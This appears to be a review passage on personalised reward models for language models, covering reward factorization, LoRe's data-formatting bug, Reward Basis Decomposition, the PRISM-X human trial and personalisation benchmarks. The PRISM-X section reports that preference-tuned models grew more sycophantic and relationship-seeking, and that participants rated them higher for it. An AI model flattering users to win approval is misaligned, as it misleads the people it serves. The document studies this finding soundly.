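Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also choose which comparisons to show. Suppose the basis has two functions and a new user has judged four pairs that differ by 2 points on the first function and not at all on the second. If the user picked the higher-scoring response in two pairs and the lower-scoring one in the other two, both weights are estimated at zero. The information about each weight is a starting value, say 1, plus the sum over pairs of σ′ times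 the squared difference, where σ′ is the slope of the choice curve, 0.25 here. That gives 1 + 4 × 0.25 × 4 = 5 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The next pair should therefore differ on the second function, and a language model writes one that does. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Twenty-eight volunteers then tested the method, each judging 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 pairs were used to fit the weights. In each of the last 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but weaker evidence that the method had found individual tastes. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, they would also have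 preferred responses shortened for everybody. Showing each volunteer some responses adapted to another volunteer would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The basis in that trial came from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits such as verbose and concise, and had a language model play 84 users with two traits apiece. Their method needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, but PRISM's participants each held separate conversations, so the researchers had language models simulate about 50 people's judgements of each prompt. In those PRISM experiments, responses chosen with the method after ten answers from a user won 80% of comparisons with unadapted ones, but the users and the judge were both language models.

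### Axes without fixed meanings

The choices don't support reading the columns of V as the tastes that divide people, with one column for formality and another for length. Suppose a basis has two functions, f₁ and f₂, and a user's score is 3f₁ + f₂. If we define g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂, the same score is 2g₁ + g₂. The user's weights change from (3, 1) to (2, 1), but every prediction stays the same, so we can't tell from any set of choices which pair of functions is the real one.

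In general, any invertible K × K matrix R allows the same change, because

(V R)(R⁻¹ w_u) = V w_u.

The individual columns and weights change, but the product V w_u, which is the user's direction in the embedding space, stays the same, as does the set of directions that the columns can form together. By choosing R, a researcher could make a column resemble a named concept to almost any degree without changing any predictions. Two users' weights are comparable only if they refer to the same V, and retraining the model can produce a different V.

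A researcher who wants readable axes has to add a rule for choosing them. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the axes along which the scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to name each one from the responses at its two ends. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits used to generate the simulated data. This is a useful check of the rule, but the simulated users were built from a few clean traits.

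Even the product V w_u can be hard to determine in practice. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 people into two groups and fitted one shared direction to each group. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, yet their scores correlated at 0.92 and predicted choices almost equally well.

### Opposite tastes on one axis

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, like the second convention for stating preferences described earlier. The weights can then be read as shares of a mixture, and the choice of R is more limited because the new weights must meet the same conditions. But the requirement prevents two users from valuing the same basis function in opposite ways. If a column of V measures verbosity, a user who dislikes verbosity needs a second column that measures its opposite.

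With one column, the restriction rules out personalisation because every user has the same score. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated users who had opposite tastes. With one column, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about as good as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights reached 89.0%. With two columns, LoRe reached 88.8%, presumably by learning a function and its opposite, which uses twice as many columns for the same set of rankings. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing weights of either sign.

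### Separating shared taste from personal taste

A low-rank model can predict choices well without having learned anything about individuals, because its user weights also carry whatever everybody likes. Eldagla and colleagues developed a method that separates the two. Reward Basis Decomposition writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so the score becomes

r_u = e · V w̄ + e · V δ_u.

The first term is the same for all users, and the second is specific to each user. Training fits both together, with a penalty on the size of each. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves a single shared reward model, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the user-specific terms contributed.

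They applied the method to 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and to 1,029 PRISM users with far fewer. They held out whole turns of conversation for testing, so that no response could appear in both the training and the test data. On Community Alignment, the unmodified reward model predicted 64.0% of choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%. All of that gain came from the shared term, while the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did.

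Eldagla and colleagues checked several explanations for this. They varied the penalty's strength, even down to zero, in case it was suppressing the personal terms, but this made no difference. They also checked the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons, in case the problem was too little data, and found no gain. Fitting new users with the rest of the model fixed didn't help either. For 60 people the model hadn't seen, the shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a personal term lowered this to 65.4% when the term was fitted to five comparisons and to 66.1% when it was fitted to 50.

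### What the method can find when it is there

A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial users, each with a known direction built from ten concepts. All the users judged responses from the same pool, and in 37% of distinct pairs, at least two users disagreed. On one split of this data, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points.

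They also planted preferences in PRISM's own data by dividing the users into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and altering the embeddings so that the chosen responses reflected those tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong, simple difference between users.

Even the weaker of the two planted signals was roughly 32 times the natural amount. It was half the length of a typical difference between two responses, while a real difference typically covers only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The test also put every user into one of two groups. Repeating it with weaker signals and more varied users would show how small a personal difference the method can detect.

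Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what this method can recover from these two datasets using one reward model's embeddings. They say the result doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently. Even among artificial users, whose tastes are linear by construction, the method matched only about half to their own direction.

The ± 0.0019 covers only variation between training runs, so another 200 people might give a somewhat different answer. Accuracy is also insensitive to small differences. If the personal terms changed the prediction for 4% of pairs and were right on 55% of those, accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. A slight preference for brevity might rarely decide between two existing responses but still matter when a model can write any number of shorter ones.

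The result also doesn't imply that people agree, since the shared direction left about a third of the choices on Community Alignment unexplained. Some of these choices may reflect stable tastes that the model can't represent, and others may reflect a passing mood, the topic or a careless click. If participants had judged some pairs twice, researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement is consistent enough for any model to predict.

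### The formatting error in LoRe's code

The null result seems to contradict the figures reported for LoRe. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, against 62.5% for a non-personalised Bradley–Terry model, after training on fewer than four comparisons per user. LoRe was equally accurate for new users, while PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% for users in its training data to 59.0% for new ones.

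Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's released code as their baseline and found an error in how it prepares the data. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list containing the text. When it formatted the conversations for the reward model, the rejected responses therefore appeared inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response from the brackets alone. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing on it didn't expose the problem. The basis also collapsed, with every column detecting the brackets.

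Once both responses had the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the reward model LoRe started from. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected a second error. LoRe can pull its basis towards the original reward model's scoring vector, but the code had loaded the model without that vector and used a column from one of the model's internal layers instead.

The 98% comes from running the released code; Bose and colleagues published a different figure. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the error had also affected the published results. It's unclear how the error produced those results, because brackets around every rejected response should have helped the non-personalised model just as much, yet its published accuracy was only 62.5%. Later reruns of LoRe on PRISM haven't come close to 71%.

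With the data corrected, LoRe's main fault on Community Alignment was overfitting. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, three points lower than the unmodified reward model. Reward Basis Decomposition, with its penalties, predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of new ones.

### Gains from newer personal reward models

Two other papers from 2026 report that personalised reward models do beat non-personalised ones. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a good starting point for the user weights. In training, it adjusts the weights by one step to fit a small part of a user's comparisons, then tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the basis so that the same single step would have worked better. Users whose choices it predicts badly count for more in these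 updates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by a probability distribution instead of a point. A network estimates the user's tastes, and how uncertain that estimate is, from a few of their past comparisons. Each basis function also has a distribution, and it gets more weight the closer that distribution is to the user's.

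The method also makes less confident predictions when the basis functions disagree. Suppose a user gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two functions that favour one response over another by 3 and −1. The weighted average is 2, which would normally mean an 88% chance that the user chooses the first response. The weighted variance is 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3. The method divides the average by √(1 + 3π/8), which lowers the chance to 79%.

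These are the published accuracies on PRISM for familiar and new users together.

| Study | Non-personalised model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | LoRe |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Cai and colleagues used 1,287 people with at least six conversations and the same kind of fixed embeddings as LoRe. Lee and colleagues used 1,246 people from a demographically balanced subset, compared only the highest- and lowest-scored response in each exchange, and trained a much smaller model in full. Within each study, though, all the methods were compared on the same data, and in both newer studies LoRe does slightly worse than a model that treats everyone alike.

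The formatting error probably didn't affect these two studies. Brackets around the rejected responses would have pushed even the non-personalised models towards 100%, but those models scored 64% and 60%.

The gains are small. Meta Reward Modeling's advantage on PRISM is half a percentage point. Cai and colleagues report a higher figure of 65.3%, but they obtained it with embeddings from a newer reward model, while most of the rival methods used the older one. On Reddit summaries, where each familiar user supplied 100 or 150 comparisons, the advantage over the non-personalised model was about one percentage point with the older embeddings.

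It is also unclear how much of the half point comes from personalisation. Without the extra emphasis on badly predicted users, the method scored 64.5%, only 0.1 points above the non-personalised model, and a developer could apply that emphasis to a shared model too. Cai and colleagues also found that two basis functions were only slightly better than one. With one function, a user's weight can reverse the order of two responses only if its sign flips, so this version is close to a shared model. On PRISM, each user's weights move by a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which probably leaves them near the common starting point.

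Lee and colleagues found a larger gain, 1.7 points on PRISM and 2 points on Reddit summaries with 150 comparisons per user. But when they replaced their cautious training loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the non-personalised model's 60.1%. The personal weights therefore helped only when trained with the cautious loss. The non-personalised model was trained with the ordinary loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would have gained from a similarly cautious one.

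The main comparisons in both papers are between separately trained models, so they can't show whether an improvement comes from capturing each user's preferences better or from training the shared part better. A direct test would keep the trained model fixed and replace each user's weights with the average weights, or with another user's, as Eldagla and colleagues did.

Lee and colleagues' method shows a larger gain on PersonalLLM, a dataset of artificial users. Ten reward models score every response, and each user's preference is a weighted sum of the ten scores. With the most varied users, the method reached 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the non-personalised model. These preferences fit the low-rank model by construction, like the planted tastes in Eldagla and colleagues' experiments. The result therefore shows that the method can recover linear preferences, but it isn't evidence that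 real people have them.

### How different the users must be

A basis can be learned only if users differ enough in how they weight its functions. Suppose there are two basis functions and everyone gives them equal weight. Users' choices then depend only on the sum, so a model could score a response five points too high on one function and five too low on the other without changing its predictions. The mistake could lead to wrong predictions for a user who cared about only one of the functions.

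*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this intuition. Regret here is what a user loses by receiving the model's top-ranked response instead of their favourite. Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights, taken together, to reveal any error in the basis that could change which response ranks first. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best fit has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If it fails, total regret for any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

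An easier condition to check is sufficient. Multiply each user's weights by themselves to form a K × K matrix, w_u w_uᵀ, and average these matrices over all users. If the average is invertible, the users are diverse enough. For people who all have weights (1, 1), the average is

[1 1; 1 1],

which has a determinant of zero. For the student, the theatre-goer and the hurried reader, with directions (1, 0), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.71, −0.71), the determinant is about 0.10, so three people suffice for two functions. K functions need at least K users whose weights aren't combinations of one another's.

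Learning can be hard even if the users' weights pass this test. If half the users have weights (1, 0.05) and the other half (1, −0.05), the average matrix has 1 and 0.0025 on its diagonal and is invertible. But an error in the second function has only 1/400 of the effect on squared prediction error that an equal error in the first has, so detecting it could take a very large number of choices. Real users who mostly agree would have weights like these, which fits the finding that the shared term in Reward Basis Decomposition accounted for all of the benefit.

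The claim that diversity is necessary should be treated with caution, because Kang's other assumptions seem to guarantee it. Kang assumes that every user's favourite response leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. Diversity fails only if two models can agree ever more closely on users' scores while still recommending different responses. A fixed margin seems to rule that out, because a small enough change in the scores can't overturn the lead. Kang's theorem about learning from recorded choices supports this, since it establishes fast learning under these assumptions without requiring diversity. The condition is therefore more useful as a guide to what makes a basis learnable than as a strict test of whether it is.

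Kang tested the theory only in simulation, with ten users, ten basis functions and preferences that were linear by design. Regret levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 choices per user. The simulated population met the diversity condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users are too similar. Kang describes the evidence from real data as mixed, citing 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which non-personalised models often matched or beat personalised ones.

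### Steering with examples instead of weights

A reward model can also adapt to a user without estimating any weights. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put examples of a preference into the model's input, before the new pair to be scored. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Changing the examples changes the scores without changing the model's parameters.

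For each response, the model returns a utility u and a confidence s. From the values for two responses, it computes a Beta distribution to represent uncertainty about the probability that the first is preferred. The distribution's mean is σ(u₁ − u₂), the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and its concentration increases with the two confidence values. It can therefore distinguish a confident prediction of an even split from a very uncertain one.

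Training rewards the model for favouring the chosen response and penalises it for moving far from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. At the strongest setting that Hong and colleagues tried, the loss on a training pair is lowest when the mean predicted probability of the chosen response is (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is 67% with one example and 94% with 16. The loss of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%.

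With more examples, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. Hong and colleagues also reversed the answers in some of the examples about moral dilemmas. The model's preferences matched the proportion of reversed answers more closely than those of a language model acting as judge. When the examples contained two conflicting preferences, the model also reached a wider range of trade-offs.

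This method doesn't need preferences to be linear, so it could in principle model someone who wants detail only in helpful answers. But it doesn't produce a vector, so a user can't see how it weighs helpfulness against brevity, and can correct that weighting only by supplying different examples. The training examples also came from a general preference dataset, on the assumption that they shared one criterion. A real person may make five choices for five different reasons, and the benchmark results don't show how well the model handles that.

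## Trials with people and benchmarks of steerability

A model can predict which of two responses someone chose and still fail to write a new one that they like. *PRISM-X* tested personalised writing with 530 people who had rated language models for the PRISM dataset in 2023. In September 2025, they returned to talk to models tuned on those ratings.

### A vector for each user

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

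- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in its instructions. For half the participants this gave only demographic details, such as age and employment. For the rest it added their own statement of how an AI should behave and a summary of their 2023 conversations and choices, written by GPT-4o. Half of the participants got a 70-billion-parameter Llama in this role.
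- The pooled model was the base model after direct preference optimisation on everybody's choices together.
- The personalised model had similar training on the same choices, but with a vector for each user.

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The personalised model places ten extra lists in front of the prompt, like a ten-word preface that corresponds to no actual words. Together these lists form the user's vector,

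e = V w,

where V contains ten components that all users share and w contains the user's ten weights. Training adjusts V, the weights and the language model together. Half of the training loss uses the person's own vector, and the other half uses a generic vector, which later serves people the model has no data on.

The formula makes the same low-rank assumption as a reward basis. But its user weights determine an input to a network, which can respond nonlinearly, whereas a reward basis multiplies scores by the weights. The trial therefore tests whether a few numbers can usefully describe a person, but it doesn't test linear scalarization. The ten components also have no names like helpfulness or verbosity.

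Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw responses from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would hypothetically pay for it per week, up to $10.

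### Most of the gain came from pooled tuning

| Model | Picked after one response | Rating compared with base | Rating after adjusting for length | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred both tuned models to the base model, but they rated the personalised model only 1.46 points above the pooled one. Pooled tuning alone achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement over the base model. For comparison, ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points even after allowing for the model, the topic and the person.

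The difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). The differences in first choices and in payments narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.054 and p = 0.052, respectively). The final rankings showed no reliable difference (p = 0.31).

Technical failures make the 1.46-point gap less certain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model had the most failures. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points, so the comparison depends on how the analysis treats errors. The main analysis adjusts for them statistically. In the paper's robustness checks, dropping every round with an error reduces the gap to 0.7 points, and dropping every participant who saw one reduces it to 0.4. Both gaps have a margin of error of about 1.4 points or more, so neither is distinguishable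 from zero. The lead in first choices hardly changes under these checks, so it is better evidence that the personalised model did something extra.

Even that lead may not come from the individual vectors, because the two models also had different training objectives. A stricter test would keep the personalised model and swap the participants' vectors. Eldagla and colleagues tried a similar swap with Reward Basis Decomposition, and it made no difference to accuracy on PRISM.

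The gap can be small even if people want different things, because the pooled model can adapt to the prompt, and a prompt carries information about its author. If people who ask about religion in a certain way tend to like a certain kind of answer, pooled tuning can learn that without identifying the user. Participants also had trouble telling the two models apart. When they picked the first response that felt most personalised to them, the pooled model did almost as well as the personalised one (p = 0.22).

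The poor result for prompting applies to these models and these prompts. The researchers didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Much of the penalty also came from response length.

### Longer and more flattering answers

All four models were instructed to answer in around 50 words, but first responses averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the base model and 262 from the prompted one. With four traits of the writing held constant, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a response by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds of being picked by 1.25 relative to the base model.

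Adjusting for length therefore removes much of the benefit of tuning. The odds of picking the tuned model's first response, relative to the base model's, fall from 1.46 to 1.14 for the personalised model and from 1.31 to 1.02, almost no advantage, for the pooled model. After the full conversations, the odds of ranking first fall from 1.70 and 1.60 to 1.19 for both tuned models.

Length can't explain the personalised model's lead over the pooled one in first choices, because their first responses were equally long on average. The odds ratio between them is about 1.1 with or without adjusting for length. The ratings are harder to interpret. People may talk longer with a model they like, and adjusting for the length of the whole conversation would then remove part of a real preference.

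Length had almost no overall effect in Community Alignment, so the strong effect here may be limited to very short answers, where another 100 characters makes the text a third longer and can add a useful fact. The result here gives little reason to think that people would want a 600-word answer lengthened by a third.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery). The table compares the two tuned models with the other two. Its third column shows how much a participant's rating changed with each extra point on a trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

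| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | about 0 |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The tuned models scored about 6.9 points higher on average than the other two. Multiplying the two columns attributes roughly 2.2 of those points to specificity, 1.9 to length, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they don't establish that more sycophancy alone would have raised a rating.

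Sycophancy also reinforced itself within conversations. When a participant's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the tuned model's next reply scored 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic reply led to a slightly more sycophantic message from the participant. Participants gave their ratings minutes after talking to the models, so the trial can't show whether they would still like the sycophancy after months of use.

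Named attributes would offer some protection against sycophancy. If a reward model scored it separately, a user or developer could give it a negative weight. With ten unnamed components, any trait that leads people to choose a response can enter any component, so a user or developer would have to find where the sycophancy is before reducing it.

### Preferences stated two years earlier

A user's stored direction is useful only if the user's tastes last. In 2023, the participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. When they reread their text about 22 months later, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

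When the researchers let participants revise the text, 47% did, usually with small changes. Of 20 groups of topics, only the wish for guidance tailored to the individual became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

This is good evidence that people's general principles are stable, but weaker evidence about their exchange rates. Someone can endorse "be clear and honest" for decades and still change how much detail they would give up for a shorter answer. Agreeing with one's own words is also an easier test than rewriting them from scratch.

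GPT-5.4 grouped the statements into six dimensions with opposite poles, including one that runs from brief to expansive responses. So some people describe their wishes in terms that a preference direction could represent. The researchers didn't report whether those who asked for brevity went on to choose shorter responses, which would directly test a stated direction.

Participants also found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on stated preferences or ratings than when preferences were inferred from sources such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions. On a scale from 0 to 100, average acceptability was 74 for the first approach and 53 for the second. This favours methods that let users set a direction themselves or that derive it from their deliberate choices.

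### Simulated users match the average person

Many personalisation methods have been tested only on language models playing users. *PRISM-X* repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, values and statement about AI behaviour. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

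The trial also provides a realistic upper limit on the accuracy of such predictions, because participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their ratings didn't always agree with their rankings.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant's ranking | Pairs of models in the same order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |
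| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

Yet the simulated users reproduced the overall results well. The strengths of the four models estimated from simulated rankings correlated with those estimated from human rankings at 0.98 and 0.99. But a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models, and the simulation that used real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one.

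Both results are possible because a simulation can match average preferences without predicting individual preferences. The odds in the human trial imply that the personalised model came first in about 33% of rankings, so always predicting it as the favourite would match slightly more participants than GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations. Like people, GPT-4o also favoured length, specificity and sycophancy, which is enough to put the models in roughly the right order.

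The errors on individual rankings came partly from the order of presentation. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the models in the corresponding screen positions best 24% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias cancels out in the averages, but it still makes predictions for individual people less accurate.

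The conversations differed too. Simulated users favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users also flattered the models more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for people, and the models behaved differently in response. A method can therefore look good in simulation partly because the models are responding to different messages.

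When a method is tested only on simulated users, a high win rate is evidence that its responses have qualities most people like, but weak evidence that it has found what distinguishes one person from another. This applies to Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated PRISM users. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer, specially trained simulators may do better, but a developer would still need to check them against individual people's choices, not just averages.

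### Picking the relevant preference from a long profile

A reward model can also receive a user's preferences as a text profile. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well reward models follow such profiles. It has 288 profiles, each pairing one of 18 sets of values with one of 16 styles.

The values come from respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Each set contains about 200 statements. The styles cover every combination of four either-or choices: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. The researchers assigned these style preferences rather than collecting them from respondents.

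For 24 questions from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote responses that took opposite stances on a survey item, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. The verbose versions averaged 218 words and the concise ones 49. Some pairs of responses differ in stance, and may also differ in style; for these, the correct choice is the response that fits the user's values. Other pairs differ only in style. There are 165,888 combinations of profile and pair.

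Without a profile, the best reward model was right 42% of the time. With the full profile it reached just under 75%, and with only the relevant preferences accuracy exceeded 99%. The last figure is so high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant information, but it does confirm that the pairs have clear answers. The 25-point gap between the full profile and the relevant preferences is the accuracy lost when a model has to find one or two useful statements among 200, many of them about topics like trust in the World Bank.

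A preference direction avoids this problem because an attribute on which two responses score the same adds nothing to v · (r₁ − r₂), however much the user cares about it. But this works only if a reward model can score all the attributes accurately, and scoring responses on 200 survey items would be a large task.

The profiles also contain less information than a direction. They record that a user prefers concise answers, which corresponds to the sign of a weight, but not how much helpfulness the user would give up for brevity. The theatre-goer and the hurried reader would have the same entry. When values and style conflict, the instructions either give one priority or leave the matter open. When they left it open, the six models favoured the response in the user's preferred style over the one that matched the user's values, by an average of 33 percentage points. A smaller test with four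 statements of each kind showed the same tendency, so the length of the value profile wasn't the cause. This tendency is the models' default and can't be counted as an error, since no user had said which mattered more.

The tested models also had stylistic defaults when given no profile. Most showed verbosity bias, favouring verbose responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores describe an older generation.

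### Criteria that change with the question

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a harder kind of profile. It started from 2,830 questions about the arts, personal life or society, each from a different user. A profile consists of ten of the user's past posts, which a search system selects for relevance to the question. Each question also has a hidden list of about five things the user wants the answer to address.

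Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the items on the list and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's criteria, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The reward model has to choose the first.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
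| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B reward model (2024) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| PAL, adapted | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's true criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

All these scores except the one in the last row come from tests without the user's profile. The 75.9% therefore measures how often Gemini 3 Flash picks the right answer without information about the user, not how well it personalises. Guessing would give 50%, so something other than the profile must be raising the score.

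Some of the criteria favor answers that most people would prefer. In one example, a user with a problem at work wants the answer to cover communication with a supervisor, and the rejected answer sticks to technical matters. The rejected answers are also somewhat worse in general. On questions about society, annotators rated them 4.30 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.97. A simple classifier using only features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, identified the chosen answer up to 65% of the time.

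The average accuracy of the general-purpose reward models fell when they received the ten posts directly. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict a list of criteria from the posts. Giving the reward models that list restored their accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile. For reward models designed for personalisation, adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results when the underlying language model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 5 of 15 when it was a 3-billion-parameter one.

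PAL's low scores are weak evidence about the ideal-point method as its inventors designed it. The benchmark has one question per user and no earlier choices from which to learn the user's weights, so Ma and colleagues used a network that predicts the weights from text. Methods that fit weights to a person's comparisons, such as LoRe, would need a similar change to run on the benchmark.

The hidden lists also differ from the attributes of a preference direction because their items can change with each question. A user may want to hear about their supervisor in one answer but not in the next. A fixed direction over helpfulness and verbosity can express that wish only if it counts as part of what "helpful" means for that user and that question. Once a model has the list, the choice is almost trivial, since one answer covers the items and the other avoids them. The benchmark therefore tests whether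 a model can work out what the user wants to hear about, but not how the user would trade one item against another.

High accuracy on the benchmark is also only weakly related to better writing. In one test, a small Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, each of six reward models chose the answer it scored highest, and a larger Qwen model graded the chosen answers against the user's true criteria. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.26. When the reward models guided reinforcement learning, it was 0.37. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier sets of personalised comparisons, but with six models a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six but ranked second in both tests.
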